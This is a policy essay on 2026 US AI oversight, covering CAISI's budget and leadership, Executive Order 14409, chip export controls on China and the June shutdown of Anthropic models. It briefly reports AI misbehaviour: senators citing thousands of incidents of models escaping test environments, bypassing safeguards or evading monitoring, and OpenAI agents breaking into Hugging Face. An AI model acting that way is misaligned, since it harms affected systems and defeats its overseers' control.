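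The institute receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). In April 2026 the administration hired a director and dismissed him within days. Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science, took over and resigned after three months. An official said everyone had understood the appointment to be temporary (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). News of the resignation came out on 20 July, the same week OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Arvind Raman, who runs the institute's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), became acting director. The Commerce Department expected to name a permanent successor within weeks, but the post was still vacant in November.

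The institute also stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems. In August, members of Congress began asking why. By then even OpenAI was urging policymakers to give the institute more money and support. AI companies have their own reasons to want a friendly federal tester, including the hope of avoiding separate testers in fifty states, but OpenAI is unlikely to have thought $10 million was enough.

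On 29 September 2026 the White House presented an executive order on "super intelligence" and a voluntary accord with AI companies (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). The order directed the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy*. By mid-October CAISI had been renamed a second time, very probably as a result, and was now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). This change was unrelated to advocates' two-year argument over the words "safety" and "security".

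The accord called for companies to do what Trump described as "tremendous self-policing". By November the administration had not said how it would check that they were doing so, although it could have given the job to its testing institute.

Control of the institute was meanwhile moving to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by The Information that the administration planned to transfer three senior CAISI officials there to work under Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to co-manage the institute about six months earlier, which would be around the time of the April dismissal. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said the institute's leaders needed to be closer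 to where the administration makes AI decisions.

Critics fear that political appointees will alter or bury findings that embarrass the technology industry. Others think that an office close to the president will have more prominence and perhaps more money. In November, ABC News reported only the same $10 million allocation, so there was no sign yet of more money. The office may be more prominent, but nobody outside the government can tell whether officials act on the institute's results while those results stay secret. The vacancies and the silence began before the October plan, so the White House link didn't cause them.

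The day after the Reuters story, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican who chairs a cybersecurity subcommittee, asked the administration to strengthen CAISI. Their letter, described in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, called for enough money and expertise, and for the capacity to test models independently, complemented by qualified outside testers. As grounds, the senators cited "tens of thousands of incidents" in which models had escaped test environments, bypassed safeguards or evaded monitoring, although Lutnick had left loss of control out of the institute's mandate sixteen months earlier.

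### Executive Order 14409

The administration's most important policy on frontier models gave the leading role to agencies other than CAISI. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to set up a system for examining powerful models before release. These agencies must consult NIST, but the order doesn't mention CAISI.

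The NSA's director uses a classified benchmark of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer can work with officials to pick those partners. The public launch may come after this limited release. The order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or permit.

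All of this concerns hacking, so a model that deceived its operators but hacked badly would fall outside the definition. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as continuing a shift from safety, such as aligning AI to human values, towards protection from external threats. Three days after the order, Trump signed a separate memorandum requiring that AI systems adopted for national security be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". CNAS had argued for something similar in March. But the requirement covers only what the security agencies use, and under the same memorandum they must work with industry to spread the most advanced models widely among their staff.

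Within weeks, observers doubted that the arrangement was voluntary. The administration had made Anthropic suspend access to a new model, and OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a few American companies at the government's request. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the result a de facto licensing regime, as did, from the left, the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. An official told CBS News that the framework was final (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*), but the administration did not publish it. In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still asked which models the framework covered and whether it prevented developers from sharing them with foreign governments. The second question matters to the British institute because its testing depends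 on early access to American models.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* is more hopeful. It argues that a government benchmark that can show when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold is a sturdier basis for oversight than Biden's 2023 order, and that a later administration could build mandatory rules on it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the benchmark and judges models by it, with nobody outside to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers' money, act as independent assessors, and that NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners.

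In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues proposed a regulator with published standards and legal powers. By autumn 2026 the American government could hold back a frontier model in practice, but it did so through secret criteria and informal pressure, and it judged models mainly on their ability to hack. This is a poor version of binding rules, because companies can't know the requirements in advance and the public can't know whether they were met. An advocate who wanted any restraint at all might still count it as progress.

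### What caused the order

Trump had planned to sign the order on 21 May but called off the ceremony a few hours beforehand. The Associated Press's *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI* (2026) reports that he was worried the order would weaken America's edge. China was part of the reason he gave reporters. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he said, adding that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead. Nextgov/FCW's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) also reports a more mundane explanation, that several chief executives couldn't attend.

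The delay's effect on the order is less clear. SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) describes the signed order as narrower than the one planned for May, and mentions reports that technology executives had pushed back. But Pompilio notes in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) that the text is nearly identical to a draft Politico published on 22 May. There may have been more than one draft, or only a few words may have changed. Either way, the president had cited competition with China, a common argument for security-minded AI policy, as a reason to delay a security measure.

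Platformer attributes the order to Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the government considered it a national security risk. (The columnist discloses being engaged to an Anthropic employee.) Anthropic had given a preview to about 50 companies, and the White House opposed its plan to extend access to about 120. The administration was also trying to cut Anthropic out of government work after a dispute over a Pentagon contract, but some officials were working to get Mythos to more agencies, and the NSA was using it to look for flaws in Microsoft's products. Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) also traces the order to concern about models like Mythos.

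The order's contents support this explanation. Its test for dangerous models measures only the ability that had just alarmed the government. Advocates who adopted security framing had written about biological weapons, chip smuggling, model theft and disloyal AI systems. If their arguments had led to the order, the test would probably cover at least biological weapons.

The timing also suggests that Mythos's capabilities changed the administration's policy more than advocates' arguments did. Trump revoked Biden's order on safety testing on the first day of his second term, and for more than a year afterwards national-security arguments for testing American models led to nothing comparable. The administration changed course within months of seeing what Mythos could do. The NSA had little need for a think tank to explain why a model that could break into computers was relevant to its work.

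Advocates can still claim a smaller share of the credit. When Google, Microsoft and xAI needed somewhere to send their models, CAISI had staff who knew how to test them, and it might not have survived under its old name. Security language also let officials who had mocked "safety" change position without admitting it. Anthropic, which has long employed people worried about catastrophic risk, chose to limit Mythos to a small group instead of simply selling it. Such company decisions may have given the government more time to react than any change of vocabulary in Washington did.

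## Chip controls and competition with China: do they serve safety?

Safety advocates and China hawks have agreed more closely on limiting AI chip sales to China than on almost any other policy. Training a frontier model takes many advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. Safety advocates argue that limiting China's access to them therefore reduces the number of projects there that can produce a dangerous system. They also argue that the limits extend the US lead, and that a developer with a comfortable lead can stop to test and repair its models without being overtaken.

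According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, concern shifted in 2021 and 2022 from the misuse of advanced AI in general to China in particular. The fear was that China, as an authoritarian state, might misuse the technology or be the first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The Biden administration then introduced its chip controls in October 2022.

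### From scarce chips to caution

In December 2025 Tarun Chhabra, a former Biden adviser, testified for Anthropic before a Senate committee. Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Brookings agrees that a shortage of compute holds Chinese laboratories back, but attributes the shortage to limited capital as well as the controls. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

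Critics answer that scarcity led Chinese engineers to make better use of the chips they had. DeepSeek built its V3 and R1 models with the H800, a weaker chip that NVIDIA had designed to comply with the rules, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) adds that better algorithms and model designs now account for more of the progress in AI. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) argues that the controls failed whether DeepSeek innovated without the best American chips or obtained them illegally.

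That dilemma is weaker than it seems. The H800 was still an NVIDIA chip, and smuggling is as much a reason to enforce the controls better as to abandon them. Efficient methods also help whoever has more chips. The evidence suggests that the controls made Chinese AI development slower and more expensive but did not stop it.

The claim that fewer chips mean fewer dangerous projects has a bigger weakness. Training a model takes a great deal of compute, but a laboratory can then publish the weights, the numbers that make up the model, for anyone to download. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that chip controls cannot prevent this, though they may slow the training of the next model. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, then the largest model with open weights. The controls also do nothing about projects in the United States, including those of OpenAI, whose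 agents broke into Hugging Face that month.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued most plainly that a lead over China would give America time to work on safety. If America were two years ahead, he told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, it might spend six months of that time making its own systems safe. He admitted that the plan might be futile, and it certainly needs a long lead. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, point out that DeepSeek released R1 only four months after OpenAI's o1, the first model of its kind, had shown that the approach worked. A four-month lead would be too short for the six months of safety work Amodei described.

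For a lead to serve safety, whoever holds it also has to use it to be cautious, and Arbel and Tokson expect a race to reward speed. The Pentagon supported that prediction in its January 2026 strategy, where it ranked slowness as a greater risk than imperfect alignment. But Anthropic did hold Mythos back from general sale, which a company with a rival close behind might not have dared to do. A lead can therefore allow caution, but no law requires anyone to use it that way.

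### Three strategies for China

The best-known arguments for staying ahead of China lead to quite different recommendations. In his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei proposed an "entente" of allied countries that would scale up AI quickly and restrict rivals' access to chips. Authoritarian countries could then share the economic benefits if they became liberal democracies, or face a coalition with a superior, AI-enhanced military. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* notes that Amodei credited the idea to a draft from RAND.

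Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, put more weight on scale and wanted a trillion-dollar programme of data centres and power stations. His 2024 essay "Situational Awareness" warned that the Chinese Communist Party would recognise the importance of AGI and that the survival of the free world was at stake.

In "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, warn that a country about to gain overwhelming AI superiority would provoke its rivals to sabotage the project with cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and advise Washington against a crash programme to gain such superiority first. They want to track chips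 mainly to keep them from terrorists and rogue states. Only two months earlier, Wang had taken out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America must win the "AI War".

The disagreement affects what counts as success for chip controls. Amodei and Aschenbrenner think a wider gap with China is safer, but "Superintelligence Strategy" implies that a wide enough gap could start the conflict everyone wants to avoid.

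### Whether to call it safety

Zilan Qian, a programme associate at the Oxford China Policy Lab, objects to advocates describing export controls as AI safety. In "Why We Shouldn't Call Export Controls 'AI Safety'", Qian describes American researchers who shared their work on export controls with Chinese nationals and assumed they would support it. If Chinese experts associate "AI safety" with an effort to hold their country back, they have less reason to discuss anything else under that name. In *Bridge or Border*, Qian argues more broadly that forcing scientists to choose between the United States and China weakens the world's defences against shared threats.

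A reply, *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, accepts the anecdotes but rejects the conclusion. It argues that American researchers move too quickly from "everyone wants to avoid extinction" to "everyone should support the controls". People may agree that only a few should control powerful AI and still disagree about who. Americans shouldn't expect Chinese help with controls that put China at a disadvantage, but a policy that favours one country can still reduce the danger. Different organisations can also divide the work, with RAND working on controls while Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, builds relationships.

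The reply compares this to nuclear weapons, where it says the world does best to prevent their spread while cooperating on safety. The comparison leaves out that countries that gave up nuclear weapons by treaty got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of eventual disarmament in return, while the United States imposed the chip controls on China without offering anything in exchange. The reply partly acknowledges this problem by proposing that America stop selling China chips altogether but let Chinese companies rent compute in monitored data centres, so that they could keep developing ordinary models.

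Qian is right about the label, at least for work with Chinese experts, but so far the controls haven't prevented all cooperation. In September 2026, with controls in force, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a regular dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting incidents, as Lee (2026) describes in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*. They did not agree to a slowdown. China's foreign ministry called Amodei's proposal for a coordinated slowdown "fearmongering", and state media called it a Cold War playbook. Since Trump didn't want a slowdown either, nobody can tell whether China would have agreed to one with a country that sold it chips.

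### The uses of the race story

In the Transformer article, Yi-Ling Liu draws on a paper co-written with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell to argue that technology companies used competition with China to defeat safety rules. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned Californians that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". The American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran advertisements about the race with China in 2025, and the project's chief executive said that state AI laws would give China a chance to surge ahead. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission on Trump's AI plan and invoked it in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright.

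Liu also doubts that China is running this race. The government's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive plan for the technology, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and focuses on spreading useful applications through the economy. The five-year plan of March 2026 mentions only exploring "development paths" for general AI. A state project to build AGI would need central control of the country's compute, and Beijing has made no concerted effort to establish it. Chan similarly told the House committee on China that the country is running several AI races at once, with efficiency a priority.

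Advocates can fairly answer part of this. Mark Zuckerberg warned senators about Chinese competitors in 2018, so companies would have used the argument whatever advocates said. A government's published plan is also weak evidence of what its companies will build. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to reach AGI. Modest Chinese spending may also partly reflect the chip controls. And a capable model with open weights is dangerous if criminals use it, whether or not the Chinese government cares about AGI.

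But some advocates gave the companies' argument more authority than it would otherwise have had. In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei himself brought up the argument that China would jump ahead if American legislation slowed the country down, and called it "absolutely correct". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds the risk that a China which isn't racing may feel compelled to start if the story takes hold. (Liu discloses that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, which also paid for much of the security-minded research described earlier.)

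Milton Mueller, writing for the Internet Governance Project (2026), thinks the safety case for chip controls contradicts itself. People who fear losing control of AI want to slow down and cooperate with other countries, while people who believe in a race want America to develop AI as fast as it can. He criticizes Anthropic for endorsing the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which asked for an international effort, while wanting to deny advanced chips to China, whose cooperation that effort would need most.

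The best reply is that the United States can slow its own AI development only if China is held back too. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* attributes this reasoning to Anthropic and its allies. A country that expects to lose the race also has good reason to agree to end it, and the controls give Washington something to trade in negotiations. It would have less to offer if it lifted them first.

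This removes the contradiction if the United States slows down alone. A joint slowdown still requires China to believe that Washington would ease the controls in exchange. Amodei's entente makes that hard to believe, because it uses the chips to secure lasting superiority over authoritarian governments. An advocate therefore has to decide whether the controls are a concession to offer China or a permanent policy, and Mueller's criticism applies to anyone who wants them to be both.

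### What happened to the controls

National-security arguments do not seem to have given advocates lasting influence over chip controls. The Trump administration blocked sales to China of the H20, another NVIDIA chip designed to comply with Biden's rules, then allowed them again in the summer of 2025. It also planned to take 15 percent of the revenue from such sales. Phenomenal World attributes the reversal to personal lobbying by Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive at the time, who told the president that America was better off with China dependent on its chips. Security experts and former officials from Trump's first administration protested to Howard Lutnick that the reversal was a "strategic misstep". Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) quotes Amodei as saying that selling the chips was "mortgaging our future as a country".

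Then in January 2026 a new rule loosened controls on selling the H200, a more powerful chip, to China. Officials' default had been to refuse licences, but they would now consider applications from eligible buyers case by case.

Advocates lost both times to people who also appealed to the national interest. Lutnick said the aim was to sell China enough that its developers would "get addicted" to American technology. The remark so angered Chinese officials that they told companies not to buy the H20, and the country's internet regulator later banned purchases of NVIDIA chips. For a time, China's government was doing more than America's to keep American chips out of the country. *Two Can Play at That Game* (Jordamøn, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Beijing was still blocking chips that Washington had spent years deciding whether to sell.

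Congress moved slowly on chip controls. The Chip Security Act would make companies verify that AI chips stay in authorised locations, a requirement close to the supply-chain monitoring that the Effective Altruism Forum post recommended in 2024. In late April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a range of export control bills, but the Chip Security Act was still going through the legislature, Chatham House reported. Bills that haven't passed when this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

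The main tightening came from the executive branch. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to use advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, wherever the data centre is. It also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule closes off much of the access to rented compute that *Export Controls Are AI Safety* proposed leaving open as a concession.

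In its announcement, the Commerce Department's export office called the rule a measure on "super intelligence" chips and credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it (BIS, 2026). The rule came days after a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers. That makes it hard to attribute the timing to advocates' arguments, although they had warned about such loopholes for years.

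Rhodium Group estimates that firm enforcement of chip controls, together with an end to H200 licences, would raise America's advantage over China in available compute from six times to twelve times in 2027. Under a more commercial policy, the advantage would peak at seven times that year and fall to between three and five times by 2030. Even the looser policy would leave the United States well ahead, so what American developers do with the lead may matter more for safety than its exact size.

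### June 2026

So far the controls had applied to hardware. On 10 June 2026 Amodei published an essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which complained that policy was moving far too slowly for AI. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports his warning that biological risks and "serious AI autonomy risks" might soon follow the hacking abilities of Mythos. Two days later, Lutnick told him that Anthropic needed a licence to provide its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person anywhere, including its own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and public access to Fable 5 returned that day.

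The reasons are still in dispute. According to Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, security researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive had told the Treasury secretary. Anthropic said that Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that other public models could do the same things. According to a report from a single source, officials feared that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, but Anthropic said nobody had raised this with it.

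Jacobin's *The New Cold War Will Be Powered by AI* found the episode ironic. Anthropic had long urged Washington to treat trade and industrial policy as matters of national security, and critics said the company was getting what it had asked for. The criticism is partly fair, since a company that asks the government to stop dangerous models can hardly object in principle when the government stops one of its own.

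The chip controls Anthropic had lobbied for were still very different from the order. A chip is a physical product that crosses a border, and its manufacturer can check it against published technical limits before selling it. Fable 5 ran on American computers, and the software stayed there when a foreigner sent it a question, so it is unclear whether anything was exported. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's legal powers.

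Anthropic had no published standard from which to learn what it had done wrong. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two standards the government might have used. It could restrict a model only if the model adds materially to what adversaries can already do with other tools. That would keep controls rare, but officials would need detailed knowledge of every competing model and might act too late. Or it could restrict any model with a sensitive ability, which is easier to administer but could cover nearly every frontier model. Hoefer notes that CAISI was already testing models and could supply the evidence, but there was no rule connecting its findings to consequences.

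The order also poorly matched the dangers that concern safety advocates. As written, it left an American criminal free to use the same trick on the same model, and only Anthropic's decision to switch everything off prevented that. A model that escapes its makers' control is just as dangerous when its users are American citizens. The wording also appears to cover testers at the British institute, since they are foreign persons.

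It also did little to contain the technology. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026) that export controls can't stop frontier AI from spreading, and in those same weeks the Chinese company Zhipu AI released GLM 5.2, which was briefly the top-ranked open-weight model. China's government did take notice. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) reports that by early July Beijing was considering export controls on its own models. In October it proposed curbs on technology exports, including AI, while the two governments were making progress on their safety talks, according to PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026), so restrictions and cooperation were increasing at the same time.

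In October Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, defended export controls as a way to make uncooperative AI companies comply. In *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, Stan (2026) reports his claim that in June Anthropic refused to withdraw a compromised model and was under export controls within two hours. Michael had publicly called Amodei a liar in an earlier dispute over military use of Anthropic's models. Even if his account is accurate, he was describing a power that officials can use against any developer that displeases them, without having to publish their reasons.

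Martijn Rasser wants Congress to create an agency that reviews the security of frontier models, with its own legal authority to order emergency measures in proportion to the problem. Rasser answers the objection that industry would capture such an agency by arguing that capture had already happened in June, when one technology company's unverified claims led the government to shut down another's products. The agency would be similar to the regulator that Anderljung and colleagues wanted in 2023. Rasser would add safeguards against political and commercial pressure, adequate funding, and a way for allied governments to recognise one another's reviews.
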